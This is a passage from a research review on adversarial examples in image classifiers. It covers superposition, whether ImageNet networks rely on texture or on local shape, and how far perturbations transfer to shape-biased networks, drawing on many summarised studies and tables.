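*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, by Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis of Goodfire, tests whether superposition causes vulnerability or the reverse, and finds that in toy networks, changing either one changes the other. The networks compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer in the data increased superposition and made the networks easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension, and in the pair of networks they compared, the average overlap between features was about half as large in the robust one.

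The relationship between superposition and vulnerability had exceptions. Vulnerability dipped when the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, and robust networks were often harder to attack than their amount of superposition would suggest. This supports Stevinson and colleagues' view that the arrangement of features matters as well as the amount of superposition.

In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, Gorton and Lewis could test only how robustness affects superposition, not the reverse, because nobody yet has a way to control superposition directly in such a network. They compared versions of the network with different amounts of adversarial training. They measured superposition indirectly with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to reconstruct a layer's activity from a few features in a large learned dictionary. More superposition should make reconstruction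 harder. The autoencoders did reconstruct the more robust networks' activity better, but adversarial training changes much else about a network, and one of those other changes might explain the improvement.

A second measurement is harder to reconcile with transfer. In the ResNet-18's last stage, a multi-step attack activated 2.8 times as many dictionary features as an ordinary image, while a one-step attack activated only 1.02 times as many. Yet in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the one-step sign method transferred better than the ten-step version. If the extra features are a sign of interference, much of that interference may be specific to the surrogate. Gorton and Lewis did not measure transfer, so this is a guess.

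### Interference in image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in image classifiers trained on small images. They inserted a narrow layer just before the final scores, so that its width controlled how much the class directions had to overlap. Then they attacked the classifiers at a budget of 2 and asked whether the overlaps predicted the side effects. One attack that turned a truck into a car, for example, also pushed the image away from "horse" and towards "ship". These are the correlations between predicted and actual side effects, leaving out the original class and the one the attack produced:

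| Width of the layer ÷ number of classes | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Vision transformer, Tiny ImageNet | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.33 |

The overlaps predict the side effects well when the layer is narrow. Transformers trained from different starting weights also developed similar overlaps, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99, and placed classes that look alike, such as cat and dog, close together. The overlaps can also predict the side effects well in a wider layer. In a transformer with 384 units before the final scores, stronger weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation between overlaps and side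 effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

However, widening the layer barely made the classifiers more robust. The CIFAR-10 transformer labelled 11.5% of attacked images correctly with the narrowest layer and 13.8% with the widest. Stevinson and colleagues take this as evidence that low capacity doesn't cause the networks' fragility. Overlap between the class directions therefore can't be the main source of fragility here either, though features may still interfere in earlier layers.

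The researchers also did not measure transfer between image classifiers, so the link between similar overlaps and shared attacks rests on the synthetic task. The similarity can also disappear. When they fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained transformer on CIFAR-10, accuracy was close to 100% and each run arranged the classes differently. The researchers suggest that networks develop similar arrangements because those networks confuse the same classes, and the fine-tuned networks confused almost none. ImageNet classifiers still make many mistakes, so they might share an arrangement. Some of them must also let class directions overlap because they have fewer dimensions than classes. A ResNet-18 has 512 dimensions for 1,000 classes, while a ResNet-50 has 2,048, enough to keep every class direction perpendicular.

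### Packing or patterns

Ilyas and colleagues attribute the weakness to patterns in the data, while the superposition account attributes it to how a network packs its features. The same feature can be robust in a network where its direction doesn't overlap with those of other features and fragile in one where it does. Correlations in the data still affect the packing, but no individual pattern has to be fragile.

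Comparing two networks that use the same patterns but pack them differently would help show which account is right. Perturbations should still transfer between them if the weakness lies in the patterns, but mostly fail to transfer if it lies in the packing. The synthetic networks trained on independent evidence come close to this test, and their 5% transfer rate supports the packing account. But in that task the evidence defines the label, so the data contain no misleading or fragile cues for the networks to share. Running the test on photographs would require separately trained classifiers with similar accuracy and measurably different packing.

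The wrong-label experiment of Ilyas and colleagues is evidence against interference. In the example with three classes, the perturbation that changes a classifier's answer from dog to bird consists mostly of truck features. A new classifier trained on such images with the label "bird" would tend to mistake trucks for birds. But the new classifiers in the real experiment recognised ordinary images fairly well. Gorton and Lewis suggest that perturbations combine individually useful features, but this doesn't explain why the combination would teach the right label. Interference is a more plausible explanation for universal perturbations, since Park and colleagues' new classifiers learned little from them.

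## Do ImageNet classifiers rely on texture or on local shape?

The first explanation of transfer assumes that ImageNet classifiers rely on texture. The main evidence is the cue-conflict test by Geirhos and colleagues, in which a standard ResNet-50 usually classified images by texture when texture and shape indicated different classes. Burgert and colleagues argue that the test is misleading and that the networks depend mostly on local shape, the contours of small parts. Which cue the networks use affects what a perturbation has to disturb and which networks should resist it.

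### Three complaints about the test

The first criticism is that style transfer copies colours and fragments of contours from the source image along with its texture, so a network that labels the result "clock" may have recognised part of a clock face. Kim and colleagues found that the classes networks recognised well from the transferred texture tended to be those they also recognised well from silhouettes or outlines, which should not happen if the texture cue contained no shape.

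Burgert and colleagues also object that the texture fills the whole picture, including the background, while the shape appears only once. A network that adds up evidence over all positions therefore gets more evidence for the texture. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested 86 networks on versions of the images with no texture in the background. Shape bias rose substantially, although the object itself had not changed. The rise was about as large as the one that training on stylized images produces on the original test. However, a plain background also makes an outline easier to see, which may explain part of the rise.

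The third complaint is that the human participants answered by clicking on icons that looked like silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape, especially when they were unsure. Nobody has measured the size of this effect, but the results of Kim and colleagues suggest that the participants often had reason to be unsure. When 22 people had to name both cues in each image, they got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture only 42%. Some of the human preference for shape may therefore come from people failing to recognise the texture. This could also explain why Geirhos and colleagues' observers kept choosing the shape after being told to ignore it.

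### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues replaced the conflict with a test of what a network can do without. They took 800 ordinary photographs in 16 categories and weakened one cue at a time:

- **Texture:** a bilateral filter averages each pixel with nearby pixels, mostly those of similar colour. This smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges.
- **Global shape:** the photograph is in nine squares, in random order.
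- **Local shape:** the photograph is in 36 squares, in random order, which also breaks up the object's parts.
- **Colour:** the photograph is grey.

Twenty people took the same test. They saw each photograph in only one version, for a fifth of a second, and chose from a list of category names instead of icons. These are the shares of their original accuracy that people and networks kept, in per cent:

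| | Texture smoothed | Global shape broken | Local shape broken | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98 | 97 | 76 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 80 | 83 | 28 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87 | 94 | 62 | 95 |
| MobileNetV3 | 76 | 80 | 22 | 86 |
| ViT (transformer) | 92 | 93 | 64 | 98 |
| Swin (transformer) | 91 | 92 | 71 | 94 |
| CLIP (transformer) | 95 | 96 | 76 | 98 |

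The standard ResNet-50 performed fairly well without fine texture, but kept only 28% of its accuracy when local shape was disrupted. The ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62%. The two models have the same architecture, so the difference must come from training. The modern recipe trains for much longer and alters the training images more heavily. But training of this kind does not explain all the differences between models, because MobileNetV3, a small convolutional network that was also trained for a long time on heavily altered images, kept only 22%. CLIP, which was trained on images paired with captions, came closest to human performance.

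### Natural, medical and satellite images

To find out whether the pattern depends on the data, Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on five collections of everyday photographs, five of medical images and five of satellite or aerial images. The collections differ in how easy they are to guess, so they rescaled the results:

relative accuracy = (accuracy without the cue − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

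A value of 1 means that removing the cue did no harm, and 0 means that the network was reduced to guessing.

For networks trained on everyday photographs, disrupting local shape did the most harm. Networks trained on aerial images depended much more on texture, which makes sense for classes such as farmland and residential areas. Colour mattered most in several medical collections, while smoothing out texture did moderate harm on tissue samples and blood cells and little on skin and retina images. Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet made the aerial classifiers up to 20% less sensitive to the loss of texture and colour.

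The chest X-rays in ChestMNIST are already grey, so removing colour has no effect. Burgert and colleagues plot the effect of smoothing them, in the main comparison and in the supplement, but give no numerical values. This result describes a network trained on X-rays, whereas the puzzle about transfer concerns ImageNet classifiers attacked with perturbations learned on X-rays.

The comparison as a whole is evidence against a fixed preference built into convolutional networks, because the same architecture learned to depend on different cues. ImageNet classifiers could still have a texture bias, but any conclusion about that depends on how fair the suppression test is.

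### Smoothing and shuffling are not equally severe

Burgert and colleagues' measurements suggest that the comparison between 80% and 28% is unfair, because the two alterations did not remove similar amounts of texture and shape. At nearly the same settings, the bilateral filter left 52% of an image's texture, measured by its local contrast and fine detail. Shuffling 36 squares left only 18% of its shape, measured by how well its edges matched those of the original. The network may have done better on the filtered images partly because about half of the texture remained. A filter that works within about 12 pixels also leaves coarse textures in place, such as the broad stripes of a zebra.

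The choice of photographs also contributed to this result. Burgert and colleagues used mostly images that a ResNet-50 had classified with the highest confidence, which probably contain several good cues. In a separate analysis of all 1,000 ImageNet classes, relative accuracy averaged 62% after smoothing and 24% after local shape was broken. Texture therefore matters considerably more than the main experiment suggests, although 88% of the classes still depended more on local shape. Recognition of zebras, corn and stone walls depended unusually little on local shape, while recognition of stingrays, bath towels and Chesapeake Bay retrievers depended unusually heavily on texture.

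Shuffling also creates artificial edges where the squares meet. To estimate their effect, the researchers copied the border lines from a shuffled image onto the original, without moving anything. These are the results for three grids, in per cent:

| Grid | Standard ResNet-50: lines only | Standard ResNet-50: shuffled | Modern ResNet-50: lines only | Modern ResNet-50: shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
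| 2 × 2 | 95 | 92 | 98 | 98 |
| 4 × 4 | 81 | 55 | 87 | 84 |
| 8 × 8 | 54 | 7 | 55 | 34 |

With the finest grid, the lines alone almost halved the accuracy of both networks. The lines also interrupt some real contours, so this drop doesn't isolate the effect of the artificial edges. But shuffling reduced accuracy far more than the lines did, at least for the standard network, so the artificial edges cannot explain the whole result.

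Modern training often pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another or blanks out a patch, and Burgert and colleagues concede that this may make a network better at handling shuffled squares. The control suggests that the modern ResNet-50 had not simply got used to sharp borders, since it tolerated the finest grid of lines no better than the standard ResNet-50 but did much better when the squares were shuffled. It may still have learned to recognise objects from a few surviving pieces, which would improve its results on shuffled images without making it less dependent on local shape in whole photographs.

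This experiment tests "local shape" at specific sizes. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the nine squares are each about 75 pixels wide and the 36 squares about 37. The standard network's relative accuracy was 83% with the larger squares but 28% with the smaller ones, so it seems to rely on patterns that span several tens of pixels. Brendel and Bethge's BagNets can classify images using patches only 33 pixels wide, but an ordinary ResNet-50 apparently uses longer contours or larger textures that the shuffling breaks up.

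### Cleaner cues and rearranged objects

Kim and colleagues tried to fix the cue-conflict test. They collected 6,000 images of 20 classes, half of which people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and half mainly by texture, such as strawberries. For the shape classes, they kept only the object's contours, drawn in white on black. For the texture classes, they cut patches from inside the object and rearranged them. People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures, so both cues were much clearer than in the original test.

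They also changed the scoring. Each image scores 1/r, where r is the correct label's rank in the network's list of all 1,000 labels, and the network's sensitivity to a cue is the average score over images. A label in second place earns 0.5 instead of nothing. ResNet-50 scored almost the same for shape (0.563) and texture (0.568), although the original test gives it a texture bias of 78%. VGG-16 still scored higher for texture (0.667) than for shape (0.553). BagNet-9 scored 0.719 for texture and 0.052 for shape, as one would expect from its tiny patches.

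The nearly equal scores show that ResNet-50 can use either shape or texture when that cue is informative. The shape images and the texture images come from different classes, which the researchers chose because one cue identifies them. The test therefore can't determine whether the network would follow shape or texture when the two conflict, as in an image of an hourglass with the surface of a strawberry.

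Separate scores for shape and texture are useful because shape bias is a ratio, which can rise even if a network doesn't recognise shapes better. One ResNet-50 with strong adversarial training had a shape bias of 74% on the original test, compared with 22% for the standard network. But it was less sensitive to both shape (0.43, compared with 0.56) and texture (0.50, compared with 0.57).

Kim and colleagues also criticise the suppression method for not fully accounting for low-level texture. When they applied it to networks trained to ignore texture, it often did not show the expected shift towards shape. This objection depends on the training having worked as intended, which is partly what such a test should check.

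None of these measures separates small contours from the layout of a whole object. Doshi and colleagues did this with visual anagrams, which are pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. In one arrangement the pieces form a wolf, for example, and in another an elephant. An image generator created 72 pairs by adjusting each set of pieces until both arrangements looked right. A network gets credit for a pair only if it identifies both animals, out of nine possible categories, so guessing would succeed about 1% of the time. These are some of the scores:

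| Network | Both animals correct (%) |
|---|---|
| BagNets | 1–6 |
| ResNet-50 | 17 |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labels | 24 |
| DINOv2-B/14, trained without labels | 61 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained on images and text | 78 |

The two ViT-B/16 networks have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, 76% and 75%, so a network can do well on ImageNet whether or not it is very sensitive to an object's overall arrangement. Training on stylized images and adversarial training both raised shape bias but made little or no difference to the anagram score, so a network can evidently rely less on texture and still not rely on how the parts fit together.

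Doshi and colleagues also found that, at every layer, ResNet-50 represented two pictures made from the same pieces more similarly than two pictures of the same animal. In EVA-CLIP, a large model trained on images and text, the effect of shared pieces had disappeared by the last layer. This comparison makes it harder to attribute ResNet-50's low score only to the anagrams' artificial, painted style, though that unfamiliar style may put ImageNet networks at a disadvantage.

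### Texture in ordinary photographs

Texture can also be enough for a confident classification when an image has no artificial conflict between texture and shape, and even when it contains no object. In *Err on the Side of Texture*, Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024) recorded which ImageNet labels a network gave to 362,880 generated images of 56 textures, such as "grid", "hairy" and "waffled". ResNet-50 labelled over 25,000 of the images, or about 7%, with more than 96% confidence. Many of the associations made sense. For example, grids were labelled as window screens and waffled surfaces as waffle irons.

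Next they looked for these textures in real photographs. They assigned each photograph the texture for which the network's typical output probabilities were most similar to its output for the photograph. Accuracy was much higher on photographs that had the usual texture for their class than on the others, by as much as 66 percentage points, depending on the network. They also applied this method to ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that ImageNet classifiers get wrong, and found that more than 90% of them did not have the usual texture for their true class.

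The second part of this evidence is partly circular, because the method infers a photograph's texture from the network's output. If a network misclassifies a photograph of a lizard as a window screen because of the lizard's outline, its output will resemble its output for grids. The method will then assign the photograph a grid texture and count the error as a texture mismatch. As an independent check, ten students chose the best of four textures for sets of 200 photographs. Their choices matched the method's labels 61% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Agreement exceeded 90% for "hairy" and "fluffy" but was only 13% for "cobwebbed". The labels do contain information about texture, but the size of the accuracy gap does not reliably measure how much texture matters.

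Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, still treat texture bias as established. They compared a standard ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50, with a version whose filters sample pixels farther apart, which favours larger shapes. After they retrained only the final layer, the modified network was more accurate than the standard one on sketches (57.6% vs 54.5%) and silhouettes (95.0% vs 92.9%), but much less accurate on dog breeds (45.0% vs 71.5%).

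More than a tenth of ImageNet's labels are dog breeds, so learning fine detail helps a classifier, but that detail need not be texture. On a collection of pure textures, the network with spread-out filters did as well as the standard one, at 46.8% compared with 46.6%. If it had simply stopped using texture, it should have done worse there too. It may instead have stopped using the small contours that distinguish breeds, such as those of the ears and muzzle.

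### The shape bias of newer models

Despite its faults, the cue-conflict test is still the most common way to compare models. Kim and colleagues found that six transformers and transformer-convolution hybrids had a shape bias of about 21 to 34%, only slightly above that of a standard ResNet-50. Two of three versions of OpenCLIP, an openly available counterpart of CLIP trained on images and text, did not differ significantly from an even split between shape and texture. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (October 2026) reported that adding language to the training of smaller image classifiers also shifted them markedly towards shape.

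Lu and colleagues achieved the highest shape bias by training networks on images altered to imitate a child's developing eyesight. On ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs, three versions of this training gave ResNet-50s a shape bias of 70%, 83% and 90%, compared with 34% for ordinary training. The last matches the score of four-year-old children. The 70% version was also slightly more accurate than the ordinary network (65.0% compared with 63.0%), while the 83% version was about four points less accurate. Reduced contrast caused most of the change in shape bias, giving 73% on its own, whereas blur alone gave 41%.

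Lu and colleagues tested whether these networks recognise shapes, using pictures in which parts of a scene, such as clouds or buildings, together form an object. Their most shape-biased network named the hidden object in 36% of the pictures, compared with 9% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 14% for one trained on stylized images. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, two general-purpose models that have since been superseded, scored 15% and 21%. However, Lu and colleagues asked these two models only to choose one of the 1,000 ImageNet labels, so a model that detected the hidden object could still reasonably have named the scene.

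### What is left of the texture claim

A network can prefer texture without needing it, so the results of the two main tests may not conflict, even though they seem to. Suppose an animal's fur provides 3 units of evidence for "cat", its shape provides 2, and no other label has more than 1. If smoothing removes the fur texture, "cat" still wins with 2 units. If elephant skin replaces the fur and provides 3 units for "elephant", then "elephant" wins by 3 to 2.

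This distinction explains the 80% but not the 28%. The imaginary network would also survive the loss of shape, by 3 to 1, while the real ResNet-50 usually failed when shuffling broke up local shape. The first complaint about the cue-conflict images could reconcile these results. If style transfer copies small contours along with the surface, a network that depends on small contours will classify cue-conflict images by their supposed texture, fail when shuffling cuts those contours apart, and cope fairly well with a filter that keeps strong edges.

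The evidence therefore suggests that convolutional networks with standard ImageNet training decide mostly from patterns up to several tens of pixels across, including both textures and pieces of contour, and take little account of how an object's parts fit together. The claim that they recognise objects by surface texture alone is too strong. Even the weaker claim applies less well to networks with modern training, and still less to those trained on images and text.

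This weaker claim may be enough to explain transfer. The texture argument depends only on faint local evidence adding up across the image, and a small perturbation can add faint contours as well as textures. Park and colleagues' universal perturbations contained such contours, and Co and colleagues' computer-drawn patterns were full of edges. If a perturbation only has to supply small contours, it would also matter less that chest X-rays have little texture.

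The weaker claim is harder to refute, however, because almost any faint pattern counts as local. It also leads to a different prediction about defences: if small contours matter as well as texture, training on stylized images may give little protection against transferred perturbations, because the network can still depend on pieces of contour. It would then be better to compare the two ResNet-50s that kept 28% and 62% of their accuracy when shuffling broke up local shape. The one that kept 62% should be harder to fool with perturbations from another network, provided that the shuffling test does measure reliance on local shape.

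## Does less reliance on texture mean less transfer?

To test whether networks that rely less on texture resist transferred perturbations, researchers have retrained the target network on stylized images. They have also varied the perturbation's texture without changing the target.

### Perturbations that attack edges

Cosgrove and Yuille attacked an edge detector that estimates, for each pixel, the probability that an edge runs through it. All their attacks took ten steps at a budget of 16. An activation attack is meant to raise the probability of an edge everywhere in the image, a suppression attack to lower it everywhere, and an untargeted attack to move the detector's output away from the original in whatever way works.

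The attack that lost most of its effect when its pixels were shuffled was an activation attack. A version that also randomly resized the image between steps was slightly stronger, cutting ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.6% to 35.0%.

The detector had never learned to classify, but its layers started with the weights of an ImageNet-trained VGG-16 and were then trained further on photographs in which people had marked the boundaries. The edge attack reduced VGG-16's accuracy the most, from 71.3% to 14.3%. By contrast, an ordinary attack on VGG-16's predicted labels, with the same budget and number of steps, left ResNet-50 at 71.4%. The detector reads edges from five depths of the network, and perturbations computed on the third depth alone transferred better to most classifiers than those from any other single depth. The edge attack may therefore work mainly by disturbing middle layers, as Huang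 and colleagues' attack does, so its success alone is weak evidence about texture.

The comparison that does bear on texture used two ResNet-50s, one trained on ImageNet and the other on ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet together. These are their accuracies, in per cent:

| Attack on the edge detector | ImageNet only | ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6 | 74.1 |
| Activation, with resizing | 35.0 | 48.8 |
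| Suppression | 45.5 | 51.8 |
| Untargeted | 46.2 | 41.0 |

Training on stylized images helped against the activation and suppression attacks but made the network more vulnerable to the untargeted attack. Cosgrove and Yuille concluded that activation and suppression obscure texture more, while the untargeted attack does more damage to shape. Their explanation is plausible but circular, because they did not measure how much texture or shape each perturbation removed, but inferred it from the accuracies they were trying to explain.

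The result for the untargeted attack suggests that training on stylized images does not simply make a network more resistant to any disturbance. If it did, the training should have helped against all three attacks.

### Ordinary surrogates and shape-biased targets

An edge detector is an unusual surrogate. In their study of shape-biased networks, Co and colleagues used ordinary classifiers instead. They computed one universal perturbation for each of several networks at a budget of 10 and tried it on the others. The targets included three ResNet-50s that differed in their training images. The table shows their error rates, in per cent. These include the photographs that each network already got wrong without a perturbation:

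| Source of the perturbation | ImageNet only | Both collections | Stylized-ImageNet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 23.9 | 25.4 | 39.8 |
| VGG-19 | 50.1 | 38.7 | 44.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | 66.0 | 51.1 | 49.9 |
| The target itself | 92.5 | 91.7 | 92.4 |

The last row supports Co and colleagues' conclusion that shape bias does not markedly help, but only for perturbations computed on the target itself. The rows for VGG-19 and DenseNet-121 measure transfer, and they show the pattern that the texture explanation predicts. The perturbation from VGG-19 raised the error rate by 26 points for the ordinary network, 13 for the network trained on both collections, and 5 for the network trained only on stylized images. For DenseNet-121, the increases were 42, 26 and 10 points.

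Greater resistance to noise probably explains only part of the difference. In 2019 tests by Naseer and colleagues, plain noise at this budget lowered an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy by about five points, so complete immunity to such noise would account for only about five points of the gap, which was 21 points for VGG-19 and 32 for DenseNet-121. The high initial error rate of the network trained only on stylized images also complicates the comparison, since the photographs it still gets right may be easy ones that are hard to disturb. But the network trained on both collections was almost as accurate as the ordinary one, and the perturbation from VGG-19 did only half as much damage to it as to the ordinary network.

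Co and colleagues also tested a fourth ResNet-50, trained on both collections and then again on ordinary photographs. Its error rate was 47% with the perturbation from VGG-19 and 61% with the one from DenseNet-121, so it had lost most of the protection. Its own universal perturbation also looked much like the ordinary network's. The protection therefore seems to depend on which features the network still uses after its last round of training, since earlier training on stylized images was not enough to preserve it.

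The results fit the texture explanation less well when the shape-biased network is the surrogate. Perturbations from the network trained only on stylized images produced error rates of 60% on VGG-19 and 51% on DenseNet-121, compared with 68% and 59% for perturbations from the ordinary ResNet-50. If transfer required both networks to rely on texture, the stylized-only network's perturbations should have had little effect on these ordinary classifiers. Perturbations from the network trained on both collections transferred better than the ordinary network's, with error rates of 79% and 71%.

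Transfer between the ordinary network and the one trained only on stylized images was also asymmetric. The ordinary network's perturbation raised the stylized-image network's error rate by about 9 points, while the stylized-image network's perturbation raised the ordinary network's by 33. One explanation is that ordinary networks use both texture and contours, while the network trained on stylized images uses mainly contours. A perturbation that disturbs contours would then harm both, but one that disturbs texture would harm only the ordinary network.

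Combining the networks helped because their weaknesses differ. Co and colleagues averaged the predicted probabilities of the three ResNet-50s in the table. The combination was 76.0% accurate on unmodified photographs and at least 20.4% accurate under every universal perturbation they computed. Each of the three alone fell to about 8% under its worst perturbation. But they computed all the perturbations on individual networks, and a perturbation computed on the combination would probably do more damage.

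### Aiming for a particular label

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, set a harder task, in which the target had to give one particular wrong label. They trained a perturbation generator to make perturbed photographs resemble real images of the chosen class in the surrogate's features. The surrogate was an ordinary ResNet-50. These are the success rates, in per cent, averaged over ten chosen labels and almost 50,000 photographs for each label:

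| Target | Budget of 16 | Budget of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet | 87.4 | 91.3 |
| ResNet-50, Stylized-ImageNet only | 30.2 | 41.5 |

A high error rate on unmodified photographs barely affects this measure, because a network that misclassifies a photograph will rarely predict one particular label out of 1,000. The low success rate on the network trained only on stylized images is therefore good evidence that perturbations transfer less well to it. The attack also worked on networks other than the surrogate, succeeding 78% of the time on VGG-19 and 82% on DenseNet-121 at a budget of 16.

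The network trained on both collections had almost no protection, although it had resisted Co and colleagues' universal perturbations fairly well. The tests differed in several ways, including the budget and the surrogate, which here had the same architecture as the target. The type of attack may also matter, because training on ordinary photographs teaches a network the textures of each class, and a generator that adds those textures can still push its prediction towards the chosen label. Texture doesn't predict the class in stylized images, so a network trained only on them would not learn to connect the two.

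Attacks transferred even to the network trained only on stylized images. When Naseer and colleagues trained the generator on four ResNets together, its success rate against this network rose from 30% to 58% at a perturbation budget of 16, and reached 71% at a budget of 32. If the four ResNets together share more with this network than any one of them does, their common weaknesses must include something other than the textures of ImageNet classes.

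### Changing the pattern instead of the network

Another kind of test keeps ordinary networks as the targets and asks which patterns fool them. Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2019), in *Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise*, generated 1,000 striped patterns with random settings and added each one to 5,000 ImageNet photographs at a budget of 12. For comparison, they used random noise that changed every pixel value by the full budget. These are the median fooling rates, in per cent:

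| Target | Striped pattern | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 55.5 | 21.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 46.8 | 25.8 |
| Inception v3 | 34.9 | 13.2 |

The direction of the stripes made little difference. The ten patterns that worked best on VGG-19 were also among the better ones on the other two networks, although they hadn't been optimised for any network. Co and colleagues suggested that the stripes resemble the filters that convolutional networks learn in their first layers. If so, the result would reflect shared representations as much as shared reliance on texture.

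In the earlier paper on computer-drawn patterns, Co and colleagues also tested patterns chosen with feedback from the target. They reported that a single pattern could fool a network on up to 90% of the images, and that the patterns hid objects from YOLO v3, a network that locates objects in a picture. An attacker who adjusted a pattern's few settings for each image needed fewer than ten queries per success on average. Co and colleagues ran none of these tests on a shape-biased classifier, so it remains unknown whether such a network would resist these patterns.

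Warnecke and Rieck (2026), in *Almost for Free*, used an even simpler attack. They passed each photograph through a filter that computes a weighted sum of each pixel and its eight neighbours, then added the result to the photograph. The attack has only nine weights for each colour channel, far too few to store the texture of fur or scales. With weights optimised on training images, it fooled VGG-13, ResNet-50 and Inception v3 on 30% to 80% of test images.

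The perturbations were strong, however. Warnecke and Rieck fixed the overall size of the change instead of the largest change to any pixel. At their main setting, the root-mean-square change was 25.5 on the scale of 0 to 255. A perturbation with a budget of 16 can change each pixel value by at most 16, so its root-mean-square change can't exceed 16.

At that strength, the filter optimised on VGG-13 worked about as well on ResNet-50 and Inception v3 as the filters optimised on those networks. Disturbing edges alone was not enough. When Warnecke and Rieck subtracted the output of a standard edge filter from the photographs, the change worked no better than noise of the same strength on VGG-13 and ResNet-50, and only slightly better on Inception v3.

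One of the optimised filters for ResNet-50 has negative weights at the centre and corners and positive weights at the sides. The weights nearly cancel out, so the filter barely changes smooth areas but strongly alters fine detail. With a slightly larger filter and a weaker perturbation, 39% of the images that fooled ResNet-50 received the label "window screen". Hoak and colleagues found that ResNet-50 gives the same label to pictures of grids, so the network may be treating the altered detail as a grid-like texture.

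*Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation* provides the clearest test of the pattern's scale. Its method optimises a small square and repeats it to fill the image, so the pattern cannot contain the outline of a large object. These are the fooling rates, in per cent, of patterns computed on ResNet-50 at a budget of 10:

| Width of the repeated square (pixels) | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | MobileNetV2 |
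|---|---|---|---|
| 224 (no repetition) | 53.0 | 41.6 | 51.5 |
| 56 | 63.8 | 58.1 | 64.0 |
| 28 | 80.1 | 66.2 | 72.3 |
| 7 | 73.1 | 34.0 | 64.0 |

Transfer to all three networks was best when the square was 28 pixels wide. That is close to the patch size Brendel and Bethge's BagNets used to classify ImageNet well, and within the range of several tens of pixels that ordinary networks seem to rely on. The result supports the idea that faint evidence repeated across the image causes much of the transfer. But a square this size can hold a beak or a window corner as easily as a patch of fur, so the test cannot separate texture from small contours.

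### Is the change in texture only a side effect?

Some evidence appears to contradict the texture explanation. Chitic, Topal and Leprévost (2022), in *Empirical Perturbation Analysis of Two Adversarial Attacks*, concluded that changes to texture are a side effect of perturbations, not how they fool a network. They attacked ten ImageNet networks at a budget of 8 with two very different methods. One was a five-step gradient attack. The other was an evolutionary algorithm that makes random changes to an image and keeps the best results, using only the network's output. Each perturbed image had to make the attacked network predict a chosen label with at least 99.9% probability.

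To detect changes in texture, they used BagNet-17, which sees only patches of 17 by 17 pixels. They compared it with an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained on Stylized-ImageNet, two networks that rely less on texture. The table shows how much the gradient attack changed the average probability of the original label:

| Network attacked | BagNet-17 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, stylized |
|---|---|---|---|
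| BagNet-17 | – | −0.05 | +0.02 |
| ResNet-50 | −0.22 | – | −0.01 |
| ResNet-50, stylized | −0.15 | −0.13 | – |

Perturbations computed on ResNet-50 clearly affected BagNet-17, so they must have changed local texture. But perturbations computed on BagNet-17 barely affected ResNet-50, which suggests that changing texture is not enough to fool it. Chitic and colleagues also mapped where BagNet-17 detected the texture of the chosen class and found it mostly away from the object, while the changes that mattered most to the attacked network were on and around it.

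This argument does not rule out texture as a cause. A change can be necessary without being sufficient, and ResNet-50 may use textures too coarse to appear in a patch of 17 pixels. The perturbations also hardly transferred. Among the ten networks, another network assigned the chosen label in 5.4% of trials with the gradient attack and in none with the evolutionary one. The study therefore mainly describes how perturbations fool the network they were made for, and perturbations that transfer may work differently.

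The small effects on other networks fit the texture explanation. When the perturbations came from the same source, confidence in the original label always fell more in the network that relied more on texture. Chitic and colleagues noticed this and concluded that texture bias seems to play a role in transfer. However, BagNet-17 may simply be more fragile, and this comparison had no noise control.

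In another test, they cut the original and perturbed images into squares 56 pixels wide, shuffled both in the same way, and measured how much the perturbation lowered other networks' confidence in the original label. In about two-thirds of cases, the effect was larger than on the intact images. The parts of a perturbation that affect several networks may therefore work locally, while the whole is specific to one network. However, shuffling also removes the object's overall shape, so the effect may have been larger because the networks had less evidence for the original label.

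### Why some photographs are easier to attack

Photographs also differ in how easily the same attack changes their labels. In the tests with striped patterns, a quarter of the photographs changed label on VGG-19 under at least 90% of the patterns, and another quarter did so under at most 18%. Liang, Liu and Pun (2026), in *OTI*, found that a simple measurement of the photograph predicts some of this variation. Their object texture intensity comes from three steps:

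1. Apply a standard edge filter to the photograph and take the absolute size of its response at each pixel.
2. Keep only the responses inside the main object, whose outline comes from a separate network.
3. Add them up and divide by the size of the whole image.

They ranked all 50,000 ImageNet validation images this way, perturbed them using a ResNet-50 or a vision transformer as the surrogate, and tested the perturbed images on eight other networks. At a perturbation budget of 10, success rates were on average 13 percentage points higher for the 10% of images with the lowest intensity than for randomly chosen images. The advantage was 12 points against adversarially trained networks, and 7 points when the attack aimed for a particular label at a budget of 16.

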